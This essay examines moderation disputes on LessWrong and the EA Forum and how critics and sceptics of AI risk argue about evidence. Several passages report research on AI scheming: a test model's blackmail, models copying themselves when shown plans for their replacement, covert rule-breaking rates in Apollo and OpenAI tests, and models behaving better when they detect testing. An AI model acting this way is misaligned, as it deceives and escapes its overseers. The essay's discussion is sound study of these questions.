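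Yudkowsky would republish his work on LessWrong only if he could delete comments, and Habryka acknowledged in the discussion of the new tools that this had been a big consideration. So one of the AI companies' harshest critics helped bring about a power that could be used against other people's criticism. That power is most useful to established authors, whatever their views. A newcomer who writes a sceptical comment under a popular post can lose the right to reply there, but will rarely have enough karma to stop others from replying to a front-page post of their own.

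In 2025 Wei Dai, a longtime member, objected that authors are especially likely to be biased about their own critics and will be tempted to silence the most effective ones. A moderator replied that banned critics can still write their own posts, which are more likely to correct the record than a comment deep in a thread. Another moderator was less sure and admitted worrying that bans suppress criticism.

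### The case against Said Achmiz

Said Achmiz began commenting on LessWrong in 2010. He helped build GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, and suggested a public log of moderators' actions. In 2025 Habryka banned him for three years.

The case brought the norms of civility and rigor into direct conflict, because Achmiz was known for demanding definitions, examples and evidence, and the moderators banned him largely for the way he did it. The case was not about AI risk, and one of the exchanges that Habryka and Davis both analyse concerns an essay about yeast.

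Habryka had spent about a hundred hours on Achmiz almost every year since taking over the site. When he asked people about LessWrong's culture, they tended to give one of two answers. Some valued it as a place that forces people to get their arguments in order. Others said they put great effort into a post, only for commenters to attack a minor point and imply that the author was stupid. Habryka thinks both descriptions are right. He often found that Achmiz's comments had helped form these impressions.

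Habryka describes two ways a forum can go wrong. In the "sneer attractor", people tear down others' work without saying exactly what is wrong with it, and each reader fills in their own complaint. In the "LinkedIn attractor", people protect one another's reputations and nobody says anything bad about a colleague. Habryka credits Achmiz with helping to keep LessWrong from becoming like LinkedIn, and adds that LessWrong "is not the EA Forum, and that is good and important". But he worries more about sneering, and he thinks Achmiz moved the site towards it.

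Habryka's main complaint is about questions that hide a judgement. In the pattern he describes, Achmiz asks something that sounds innocent but implies that the author has been careless. The author writes a long answer, and Achmiz dismisses it. When asked what standard he is applying, Achmiz denies that he is judging anyone. Habryka does not object to polite questions that point to a flaw, which are normal in a mathematics department. But in a seminar, tone of voice usually shows what the questioner means, and someone who keeps asking questions with easy answers loses standing. On a forum, new readers who do not know the history arrive all the time.

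Habryka guesses that answering a critical comment to readers' satisfaction takes about five times as long as writing it. At that rate, a critic who spends half an hour writing ten questions gives the author two and a half hours of work. The critic can also leave the discussion at any point without embarrassment. Habryka thinks that this imbalance does little harm among people who trust each other, but that a hostile commenter can use it to wear down almost any author, however good the post.

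Habryka refers readers to Scott Alexander's essay on isolated demands for rigor, which is about demanding rigor selectively. Habryka describes a different problem, in which a person can exhaust everyone by asking them all the same hard questions.

Habryka also argues that moderators should punish veiled aggression severely because it is hard to prove. A penalty deters an offender only if it is greater than the gain from the offence divided by the probability of being caught, so if moderators catch one case in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. A reader objected that this ignores people whom moderators punish by mistake, and Habryka agreed that they should count. The objection is serious here because the evidence for a hidden insult is mostly how other people read the comment.

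He considered appointing independent judges but decided that one person should take responsibility. He had little faith in committees, whose members often have no stake in the outcome.

### Davis's reply

Davis has written more than 100 posts for LessWrong and is a friend of Achmiz, who advised him on drafts of the reply. Davis rejects the idea that criticism is a punishment. He says that if LessWrong forces people to get their arguments in order, it's because commenters point out mistakes, including minor ones.

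Davis also complains that Habryka never examines whether Achmiz's criticisms were correct. In 2018 Benjamin Hoffman published an essay on teaching that used yeast as its example. Achmiz quoted two passages that seemed to conflict and added only "Hm." Later he disputed Hoffman's claim that the essay would let a reader make hard cider, and cited instructions warning that simple methods give poor results. Habryka presents these comments as insinuation and dismissal. Davis replies that it matters whether the essay would teach anyone to make cider. He also found that Habryka had called one of Achmiz's longer comments in the same thread "a great comment", though Habryka now says that Achmiz did little of the thinking there.

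A commenter on Davis's post distinguished helpful corrections from unhelpful ones. If a sum in a proof starts from 0 when it should start from 1, pointing this out helps, even if the proof survives the correction. If a friend says "I need to fill my car with gas", replying that gas belongs in the tank and not on the seats does not help. The commenter thought Achmiz's "Hm" was more like the remark about the car. Davis answered that people who dislike criticism have a motive to dismiss real errors as quibbles. Both points can be true, and moderators cannot tell a correction from a quibble without considering the argument itself.

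Davis doubts that open hostility would be better than veiled judgement. An honest author who is asked for examples can simply give them, but would be insulted by "I think you're bluffing". When Davis wrote of "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned him that such language could get him banned elsewhere on the site. Davis concludes that the actual offence is thinking badly of the wrong people, even if the criticism is polite.

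The moderators' treatment of dissent only partly supports him. One member wrote a post asking which leading authors Achmiz had driven away. It had earned 48 karma when Habryka turned it into a comment under his own announcement, to keep the argument in one place. But Davis's reply, in which he declares his "extreme disdain" for the whole moderation team, stayed up as a post and had about 70 karma.

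### Whether authors can just ignore a critic

Davis calls the fivefold difference in effort irrelevant. He argues that checking something is often easier than producing it, and that an honest author should be glad when others do the checking. Authors can ignore bad questions, and readers can downvote them. He adds that probing questions seldom earn much karma, while thorough answers often do, so the person who does more work gets more credit.

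Habryka disputes the part about votes. He believes that after about three replies almost nobody votes except moderators and a few very active members interested in Achmiz, so the author sees Achmiz's comments voted up and their own voted down. He admits he has not looked at the voting data. Neither man gives figures, although someone could compare the public comment scores.

Davis's advice to ignore bad questions also conflicts somewhat with his argument that readers may reasonably take an author's silence as some evidence that the author has no answer. If they do, an author who doubts that readers will recognise a bad question has a reason to answer it. Achmiz went further in 2020, writing that an author who leaves a simple request for clarification unanswered "should be interpreted as ignorant". He explained the same day that somebody else could supply the answer, and in 2023 he told people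 to ignore comments they found useless, but many authors would have seen only the question under their post and none of these remarks.

Davis's strongest practical point is that authors could already ban Achmiz from their own posts, as eight had done. That would have spared them his questions and left him free to question everyone else. Habryka answers that Achmiz kept calling for public censure of authors who banned him. In 2023 the moderators told him to stop doing this and limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. By Habryka's account, he behaved better for a while and then resumed, and shortly before the site banned him, he and others called an author a coward for banning him. Davis considers Achmiz's comments about authors' bans reasonable, since people who can no longer reply in a discussion may want to say so elsewhere.

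Banning him from the whole site therefore protected authors who did not want to hear from him, but it also took him away from authors who did, including Davis, who says he relied on the critic to find flaws in drafts.

### Who left, and who stayed

Habryka wrote that many leading authors named Achmiz as a top reason they didn't want to post or comment. Davis checked some of the names, and Scott Alexander told him he could not remember any personal experience of Achmiz, though he later said he trusted Habryka's account of an old conversation. Another author on Habryka's list, Jacob Falkovich, had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz had "flipped entirely to become positive". But Davis also found that the writer Duncan Sabien had withheld a post because of Achmiz, and several others disliked his comments or wanted him gone. Habryka says he would have made the same decision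 without complaints from prominent authors.

Departures among less prominent people are harder to count. One former reader wrote after the ban that fear of Achmiz was perhaps an eighth of their reason for drifting away. A list of leading authors would not show such a loss, which resembles Wikipedia's loss of well-meaning newcomers.

Other people valued his comments. Hashem used to read whatever Achmiz wrote and found this helpful for getting used to the site's culture, though it taught little about how rationalists think. A commenter on Davis's post had watched several discussions "with horror" and felt safer when Achmiz stepped in, but supported the moderators' right to ban him. At least one regular announced they were closing their account in protest at the ban.

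These testimonies show that demands for rigor can drive people out even when they contain no insults, and that enforcing civility can remove someone whom others relied on to make those demands. They are not enough to tell whether LessWrong gained more contributors than it lost.

### Manners at the Royal Society

Vaniver, a moderator who sits on Lightcone's board, gave the fullest answer to Davis. In the comments on Davis's post, he argued that a forum makes more progress in the long run if it enforces a minimum of social grace, because people have to want to keep contributing. He did not claim that the ban put correctness before everything else. He said the moderators had spent years asking Achmiz to be easier to deal with, and that Davis and Achmiz seemed to give some of the downsides no weight.

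Vaniver's example was the Royal Society, the scientific academy founded in London in 1660. He thinks it succeeded partly because its members took care of one another's feelings, which kept them attending meetings and supplying data. Davis had assumed the experimental method explained its success, and pointed to its motto, usually translated as "take nobody's word for it". Vaniver acknowledged that he was relying mainly on one historian.

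Another commenter, who had read some of the original sources, suggested that the Society's manners were meant to let members check each other's work. Gentlemen of the time might fight a duel over an accusation of lying, so the members agreed that trying to repeat someone's experiment was no insult. When they got a different result, they reported only that. If this is right, the Society's civility norm made its rigor norm workable.

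That arrangement would be hard to copy in arguments about AI companies, because critics often lack the models and records they would need to repeat a company's tests. They may be able to offer only a question or an accusation.

### Who would have to do the answering

Habryka's ratio applies to any subject, but an author whose readers disagree will get more questions. Suppose that a LessWrong post warning of catastrophe draws four critical questions and a sceptical post draws 20, each of which took three minutes to write. If answering a question takes five times as long as writing it, the first author needs an hour to answer them all and the sceptic needs five. The sceptic may then decide not to post again, even though nobody was rude or applied a double standard. The same could happen to a defender of OpenAI, or to a critic of Anthropic if many of its employees joined the discussion.

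Employees bound by confidentiality may be unable to answer, and readers who mistake their silence for ignorance will often be wrong.

A moderator could reduce these burdens by limiting how many questions one person may ask, whatever position they hold. Habryka instead wants moderators to consider what a commenter seems to imply, and says they must be able to "police the vibe" without always explaining how the words produce it. The same request for evidence may sound curious from an ally but sneering from an opponent, and an outsider would find it very hard to check whether moderators had treated the two evenly.

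Habryka acknowledges that people who help the site are allowed to behave badly for longer, and that Achmiz's work on GreaterWrong and related projects substantially raised the threshold for banning him. Rewarding useful work is understandable, but it means that moderators treat the same comment differently depending on who wrote it. In an argument about AI, a well-known safety researcher would probably get more patience than an unknown sceptic or a visiting campaigner who wrote the same words.

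## The evidence demanded of AI risk arguments and of sceptical ones

Once moderators have let someone post, readers decide how much evidence they want before they take the conclusion seriously. Sceptics and people who fear extinction from AI in effect accuse each other of isolated demands for rigor. Sceptics say forum readers accept stories about extinction on evidence they would reject on any other subject. People who fear extinction say sceptics demand experiments on a danger that nobody can safely test, and dismiss the theory without reading it.

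### The case against "stories of doom"

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the sceptics' complaint against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a financial interest in the debate. Their argument has five main steps.

1. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about current training methods. They think these methods will produce AIs with alien preferences, which will kill everyone as a side effect once they are powerful enough. Evidence from today's models should therefore bear on the claim.
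2. The book offers very little such evidence. Its main chapter on the subject includes a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about a fictional AI called Mink. An online appendix lists six kinds of real misbehaviour, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and antisemitism from the chatbot Grok. But humans do these things too, and models do them rarely.
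3. Yudkowsky and Soares discount the evidence on the other side. They hold that friendly behaviour reveals little about a model's motives, because companies train models to seem friendly. No observation could then count against the theory.
4. The theory relies on a poor analogy with evolution. Natural selection works only through genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection directly, so developers should get something much closer to what they train for.
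5. Developers can find and fix problems in weak models before strong ones arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sharp line between AIs too weak to resist control and AIs able to kill everyone, but most technologies develop gradually.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that the book is closer to theology than to science.

The first step is fair, because Barnett and colleagues ask only for a theory that predicts something about present systems, not for an existing hostile superintelligence. The second is less reassuring than they suggest, since humans have blackmailed and killed one another throughout history. A commenter on an EA Forum repost of the essay objected that any single human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too. Barnett and colleagues also set aside models' strange behaviour in response to hostile prompts, because future AIs may never face such prompts. That is reasonable,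 but it lets them discount inconvenient evidence in much the way they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of doing.

They support the fourth step partly with their own analogy, that a child raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will predictably come to condemn it. By the standard they apply to the book, this analogy also needs supporting data from AI models.

They do have a track record to cite for the fifth step. OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and patched them. But none of those models could stop anyone from patching it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs resemble Microsoft, which nobody can easily shut down but which can't take over the world. The length of that period depends on the pace of progress. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's progress on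 well-specified tasks roughly doubled, so the middle period could exist but be too short to use.

The replies on the EA Forum were mostly about what counts as evidence. One member complained that Barnett and colleagues would accept only empirical evidence. Another argued that many of the risks follow logically from what a very capable system could do, and might not appear in weaker ones. This member added that when researchers do produce the risky behaviour in a weak model, people dismiss the experiment as contrived. A third had not read the book but had heard Yudkowsky and Soares on podcasts, and wanted them to rely more on empirical evidence.

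### What a passed test should count for

The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable depends on how much a model's good behaviour should lower suspicion. Barnett and colleagues compare the suspicion to worrying that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. They argue that many motives could explain the cookies, but that suspecting a plot without specific evidence would be silly.

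A failed safety test can be much stronger evidence than a passed one. Suppose a researcher is 50% confident that a model has hostile goals. She thinks a hostile model would pass her test 90% of the time, because it can often tell that it is being tested, and that a harmless one would pass 99% of the time. Her confidence should rise to 91% (0.05/0.055) if the model fails and fall to 48% (0.45/0.945) if it passes.

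Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore treat failures as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence without contradiction. They can treat good behaviour as no evidence only if they think hostile and harmless models would pass tests equally often. In that case, they should tell readers what other observation could change their own minds.

Barnett and colleagues could answer that people use these models millions of times a day, so even weak evidence adds up. It does if a hostile model has a fresh chance of revealing its goals in every conversation. But if a model that can hide its goals once can hide them every time, a million friendly conversations provide almost no more evidence than one. The cookies are different because we know a great deal about office workers from other sources, including that very few of them poison people.

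### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, raised a narrower objection in 2024. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three ways to estimate the risk. A forecaster can count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but human extinction has no close precedent. She can calculate from a tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path, but no such theory of AI exists. The remaining option is her own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too weak a basis for policies that restrict other people.

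Forecasters can prove they have good judgement by keeping score, but scores are little help in judging forecasts of rare events. If one forecaster gives each of 100 unlikely disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance, the first expects one disaster and the second expects 0.1. Most likely there will be one or none, which hardly shows whose estimate is better. A forecaster's good record on elections also doesn't show that her 1% is better than someone else's 0.1%.

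The estimates also differ a lot. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions, gave 0.38%. Both groups also thought it unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this about a 2% chance and the experts about 9%, but AI systems did it in July 2025. This is a reason to doubt forecasts of slow progress, though a forecaster who underestimates the speed of progress may still be right about the danger.

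Survey answers may not reflect settled opinions. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an EA Forum post, suggests that many machine learning researchers do not consider literal extinction as an outcome, because the case for it is harder to make under more conservative standards of evidence. These researchers may still give a number when surveyed. If this is right, people who apply a strict rigor norm will reject claims about extinction more often than claims about smaller harms, even when they apply it fairly.

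Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to low estimates as well as high ones, because a sceptic who calls the risk negligible is also giving a probability without past cases or a tested theory. A government that does nothing because it distrusts every estimate has in practice sided with those who gave low ones. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. This approach is reasonable for measures such as better accident reporting, but it is less helpful in deciding on a worldwide halt, which makes sense only if the risk is above some threshold.

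### Scheming models and signing apes

The EA Forum member had a point about people dismissing experiments as contrived, but some experiments deserve it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, examines research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The paper compares this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Several teams reported that their apes could form sentences. One of the researchers, Herbert Terrace, then studied recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs imitated what his teachers had just signed.

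Summerfield and colleagues worry that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, attributes human motives to models too readily and lacks a clear theory to test. For example, a researcher might tell a model to reach its goal no matter what, let it find plans for its replacement, and then watch it try to copy itself elsewhere. Unless she also runs the test without that instruction, she cannot tell whether the model was scheming or just doing what she told it to do.

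Summerfield and colleagues also warn that worried researchers "may be naturally prone to over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours", as quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Most of the papers come from a small, close community and have overlapping authors. Summerfield and colleagues still don't dismiss the danger. Sigal Samuel, who covered the paper for Vox, wrote that they want more rigor because they take the risks seriously.

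The evidence has since improved. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, published a study with OpenAI that used more than 180 test environments and compared models before and after training meant to prevent covert rule-breaking. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards. The study largely answers the complaint about anecdotes. The 0.4% figure is harder to interpret, because the researchers found that models behaved better when they realised they were in a test.

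AI companies have since reported covert misbehaviour in ordinary work, so the evidence no longer comes only from scenarios that researchers built to provoke it. The evidence still does not establish the alien motives that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. But Barnett and colleagues' remark that people rarely catch AIs plotting to kill everyone now leaves out a good deal of less serious deception.

### arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers

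Most researchers in computer science post their work on arXiv, a free online archive, before peer review. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would require peer review and acceptance by a journal or conference before considering review articles, which survey existing research, or position papers, which argue for a view.

Moderators had previously accepted review and position papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library. arXiv attributed the rule to a flood of papers, which generative AI had worsened by making papers without new results quick to write. According to The Decoder, arXiv complained that many of the reviews were little more than annotated bibliographies. It also said the rule was not technically new, since it had never officially accepted reviews or position papers.

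Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested arXiv's reason for the rule, which arXiv had given without figures. Reviews were more likely than other papers to contain AI-generated text. But there are far fewer reviews, and the estimated number of AI-generated papers was almost six times higher among non-reviews. A complete ban on reviews would therefore leave about six in seven AI-generated papers. The rule could also halve the number of papers in the subject Computers and Society.

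The rule applies whatever a paper concludes, but it affects arguments much more than experiments. An AI company can post its test results at once, but someone who wants to argue that the results prove little, or that there are theoretical reasons to expect disaster anyway, may have to get through peer review first. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. This delays both people who argue that AI could cause extinction and their critics. Researchers on the social effects of AI probably lose the most time, because so much of their work is in the Computers and Society category. Regular LessWrong users can at least publish their essays on the site and find readers.

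In October 2026 arXiv added a limit on how much anyone can submit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The 40,363 submissions arXiv received that September, up from 20,569 in September 2024, had produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Avasthi (2026), who criticises both rules, gives the limit as two submissions a month, including rejected ones. She objects that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. The limit applies to experiments and arguments alike, so it lacks the earlier rule's unequal effect on arguments.

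### A stricter code for safety research

Barnett and colleagues want evidence from anyone who claims that AI is dangerous, but Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, places the heavier burden on anyone who claims that it is safe. Ordinary AI research needs only a high average score to show that a system can do something, such as recognise faces, whereas safety research has to show that a system will not do something, even when people or the system itself try to get around the test. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time may still be unacceptable because of what it does the other 0.1%.

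Navaie holds that the worse and less reversible a failure would be, the stronger the evidence for a safety claim should be. He takes this principle from fields such as aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. He does not propose that number for AI, because nobody has the accident records needed to calculate it.

Navaie proposes a code with eight principles, including independent verification, and a scoring system that journals, funders and companies could use. The code has four levels of disclosure, so that researchers can withhold dangerous or commercially confidential details and still let someone check their claims. This would suit cases such as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. Navaie scored ten papers on AI alignment himself to see how far current practice falls short of the code.

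| Practice | Papers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 |
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 |

The sample was only ten papers, and a second person might have scored them differently. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for independent verification runs from 0 to 28%, so the practice is probably uncommon. A larger study with two scorers is under way. Navaie also points out that nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations, though his bar for this was low.

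Navaie comes close in one place to the fault that Barnett and colleagues complain about. He writes that when a model seems to pass a test, this "may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", meaning that the model has hidden its real goals. Passing is evidence of deception only if deceptive models pass more often than honest ones. That could happen if, for instance, honest models make mistakes that deceptive ones take care to avoid, but a researcher would have to show it for the test in question.

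Navaie could be right about the evidence, and so could Barnett and colleagues. Perhaps nobody has shown either that advanced AI will be dangerous or that it will be safe. They would then disagree only about what to do in the meantime, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong in each direction. A forum reader who asks only one side for proof has already chosen the other side's view as the default.

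### The reception of sceptics and outsiders

For years, very few sceptical experts wrote down, point by point, where they disagreed with the field's main arguments. In a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel said these arguments had received too little scrutiny for the money and careers they were attracting (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). Garfinkel supported expanding the field, so nobody could dismiss him as hostile to it.

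One argument he criticised was that most possible goals for a powerful AI would be disastrous, so a disastrous goal is likely. He answered that most possible ways to build an airplane leave at least one window open, yet engineers build planes with the windows closed. The likely outcome depends on what the development process tends to select. Five years later, Yudkowsky and Soares still argued that most possible goals behind a model's friendly behaviour would turn out badly. They may have a good reply, since a model's goals are harder to inspect than a window, but the passage that Barnett and colleagues quote does not give it.

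Some treatments of scepticism assume from the start that it is wrong. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, surveyed objections to AI risk and sorted them by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". One objection is that a catastrophe requires a long series of events, and that the failure of any one would prevent it. They call this incorrect because AI already does harm and a machine in the wrong hands is a disaster, but this doesn't address how likely the whole series is. They separate sceptics, who think the risk is exaggerated, from "denialists", who think it doesn't exist, and describe the sceptics with respect. Still, a paper that sorted arguments for extinction by type of error would be poorly received on LessWrong.

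Ignorance of the existing replies is also a problem, as LessWrong's moderators say. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, a summary of interviews with 22 sceptics within effective altruism, found that some had well-reasoned arguments, while others had stopped thinking about the subject without ever coming across convincing refutations of the points they relied on.

Experts from other fields can find that their methods are not accepted as rigorous. Roel Dobbe works on system safety, a discipline that has studied accidents in software-based systems for decades. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) criticises the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by 96 experts, for concentrating on technical fixes to AI models. He argues that safety depends on the whole system, including the operators and the organisation's management. The report mentioned system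 safety but left it out of the summary that most policymakers would read. A forum that accepts only technical or mathematical work as rigorous would also leave out this wider view of safety.

Sceptics also exclude people. *How political blinders hinder thought*, another EA Forum post, describes a discussion on the philosophy blog Daily Nous about a document that Anthropic used to shape its model's character. The comment with the most votes read: "AI aren't agents, so this is pointless. Stop rehashing tech bro talking points." The first sentence is an argument, though a weak one, since a system can do harm whether or not it is an agent. The second dismisses a question because of who else asks it. A philosopher interested in alignment might find it as hard to get a hearing there as a sceptic does on LessWrong.

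### An insular field

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues tried to explain how people in AI safety came to share a view. They argue that four activities reinforce one another: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. The same community recruits newcomers, produces the research and forecasts they read, and offers prizes for more work on its questions. Its members then carry the ideas into companies, universities and government. This plausibly explains how a group could become confident without much outside criticism, but any successful new field would look similar, even if its views were correct.

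Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, its own main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, and that researchers in the San Francisco area often live with, work with and date one another. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a research team, said it was much easier to take someone he knew than to vet a stranger. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues. Some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others said they didn't know how to write such papers.

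Insularity has drawbacks even for people who are right. Researchers in language processing complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models keep reinventing existing methods. But Krueger recalls that until recently most academics considered alignment work "very fringe", so its supporters had good reason to build their own institutions.

AI companies may have the opposite bias. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. If that is accurate, OpenAI made an isolated demand for rigor as clear as any on the forums.

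Carla Zoe Cremer has described a similar double standard among people who study existential risk. In 2021 she and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, which argued that a small group with unusual moral views dominated the field and that the field needed more democratic methods. In an EA Forum post about the paper's reception, Cremer wrote that critics demanded far more proof from it than from papers closer to the orthodox view. She also wrote that some colleagues had urged her and Kemp not to publish, partly for fear of upsetting funders.

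Her account is first-hand but gives only one side. A reviewer who simply thought the paper weak would also have asked for more evidence, and outsiders can't compare the comments she received with those on an orthodox paper of similar quality. The fear about funders is more telling, because it has nothing to do with whether the paper was right. She met resistance in private but got a hearing on the EA Forum, where many members upvoted her complaint.

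### The limit on Yarrow Bouchard

A more recent dispute concerns Yarrow Bouchard, a sceptic who doubts that human-level AI is close and who had encouraged the member who reposted *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Since January 2026 the EA Forum's moderators have allowed Bouchard only two comments a week. Bouchard thought they had made an editorial decision because they want a collaborative site without much debate, but admitted to finding their explanation confusing and guessing at part of it.

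Tremlett, who leads the moderators, disagreed with almost every part of this account. He wrote that the moderators had acted because of how Bouchard disagreed with people, not because of the disagreement itself. He mentioned repeated sneering and long, unproductive disputes, which he blamed on overly literal readings and defensiveness. By his recollection, Bouchard once wrote almost a fifth of the forum's words in a week. Tremlett called critical voices crucial and said Bouchard could be a valuable contributor in small doses, which was why the moderators chose a limit.

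He also cited Habryka's point that some comments take far more effort to answer than to write. Another member found this odd, because Said Achmiz was notorious for very short questions, whereas Bouchard writes long comments and states criticisms openly. A principle that covers both a one-word question and an essay leaves moderators a lot of discretion, though both can be a real burden to answer. One occasional contributor thanked the moderators and said that long exchanges like those in the thread often put them off taking part.

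Tremlett's reasons were partly about content. He wrote that Bouchard's comments often contained misunderstandings that were hard to dispel. To recognise a misunderstanding, unlike an insult, a moderator has to decide who is right about AI. If most members believe dangerous AI is near, a sceptic's objections will look like misunderstandings more often than a believer's.

Bouchard said that the moderators first complained of snark and later of unproductive disagreement, and that a request for examples went unanswered because Tremlett had no time. Bouchard also said that some members used the laughing reaction to mock people. Tremlett answered that this breaks the norms and has almost always led to at least a message from a moderator. He prefers private messages because a public warning would embarrass people over small offences. But when warnings are private, members cannot check whether believers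 get as many as sceptics. Tremlett said he would ask the other moderators about announcing such decisions publicly again.

One member who expected to disagree with Bouchard about AI thought that a ban was unjustified and that others in those arguments had sometimes behaved worse. Testing this would require comparing Bouchard's comments with equally long and sharp ones by people who hold the popular view, which nobody seems to have done.

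### When the well-read agree

People who fear AI often answer sceptics by pointing out that those who have studied the arguments most closely tend to be worried. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, explains why this may prove little, citing a blog post by the economist Philip Trammell, *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?*. Trammell argues that people who find the first argument unconvincing seldom read the next one, so those who have read them all are mostly people who were convinced at the start.

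Imagine that 1,000 capable people read an introduction to AI risk, and it persuades 200 of them. Half of those 200 go on to read the deeper literature, as do 1% of the other 800. The well-read group then consists of 100 believers and 8 doubters. Even if the deeper literature changes no one's mind, 93% of the well-read will believe in the risk, compared with 20% of the original 1,000.

The deeper arguments could even be bad. If a fifth of the believers who read them stop believing and none of the doubters are converted, 80 of the 108 well-read people, or 74%, will still believe. An observer who saw only that figure might take it as proof that study leads to belief, even though the only people in this example who changed their minds were believers who began to doubt.

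Sempere quotes members of his forecasting group who compare the case for AI risk to Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so the defenders have a reply to every common objection, whether or not Christianity is true. Similarly, a person who thinks the case for AI risk is nonsense will rarely spend years writing a better rebuttal. The same members point out that this imbalance does not make a view wrong, since defenders of evolution also have a ready answer to each creationist argument.

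A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, thought Sempere made too much of this. He argued that the field is fairly old and that people have searched for arguments on both sides. Ten times the effort gives one side a large advantage in finding the tenth argument, but only a small one in finding the thousandth. He added that readers can examine the arguments instead of counting who agrees. This is good advice for someone with plenty of time, but selection still matters for most people, because they have to rely partly on what the experts think.

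*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% of whom had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek power and resist shutdown. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. They might worry more if they read more, or they may have read little because the subject never seemed worth their time. These two explanations are hard to separate.

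A researcher could tell the explanations apart by choosing readers without regard to their opinions and paying them to study both sides. The 2022 tournament came fairly close, since its organisers chose the superforecasters for their forecasting record and had them exchange arguments with experts for months. The superforecasters still estimated a much lower risk than the experts did. This supports Sempere, though the superforecasters may have lacked the technical knowledge to judge the arguments, and they underestimated AI progress.

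An argument's effect also depends on what people read alongside it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, showed arguments for AI risk to members of the American public in what it calls a casual survey. A commenter on the results noted that adding counterarguments had dramatically reversed the arguments' effect. The commenter suggested following each counterargument with a response, but admitted that this might just reverse the effect again. A newcomer's opinion may therefore depend on where she stops reading, and on LessWrong the last thing she reads will probably be a reply from someone worried about AI risk.

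The selection argument applies to other groups too. A philosopher who decides early that alignment is a "tech bro" subject will read mostly people who agree, so near-unanimity among such philosophers would be equally weak evidence. People who expect advanced AI to be a disaster rarely apply to build it, so an AI company's staff would probably consider its work worthwhile even if the case for it were poor.

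## The dispute over how to criticise AI companies

Employees of AI companies post on LessWrong alongside people who think those companies may get everyone killed. Some members believe the criticism there drives away people who know a lot about the technology, while others believe the forums have been much too gentle with the companies. Most of the arguments appear in two LessWrong threads, where participants largely agree about politeness but disagree about where to make accusations and how much proof they need.

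### Less rude, but not less hostile

Ryan Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, started one of the threads. He thought LessWrong had plenty of problems, but he wanted much more of the discussion about AI to happen there instead of on X. He suggested that members respond to research more as researchers usually do and avoid being unnecessarily rude, but he did not ask them to be less hostile.

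A rude comment shows contempt for a person, whereas a hostile one opposes what a person or organisation is doing. Greenblatt's own posts show that a comment can be hostile without being rude. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter security for its most capable models. About a week earlier it had changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises as models improve. The new version no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had some access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Greenblatt wrote that he appreciated the new protections, but that a company shouldn't quietly lower a standard at the last minute to meet it. He also said what he did not know, including how many employees had this access.

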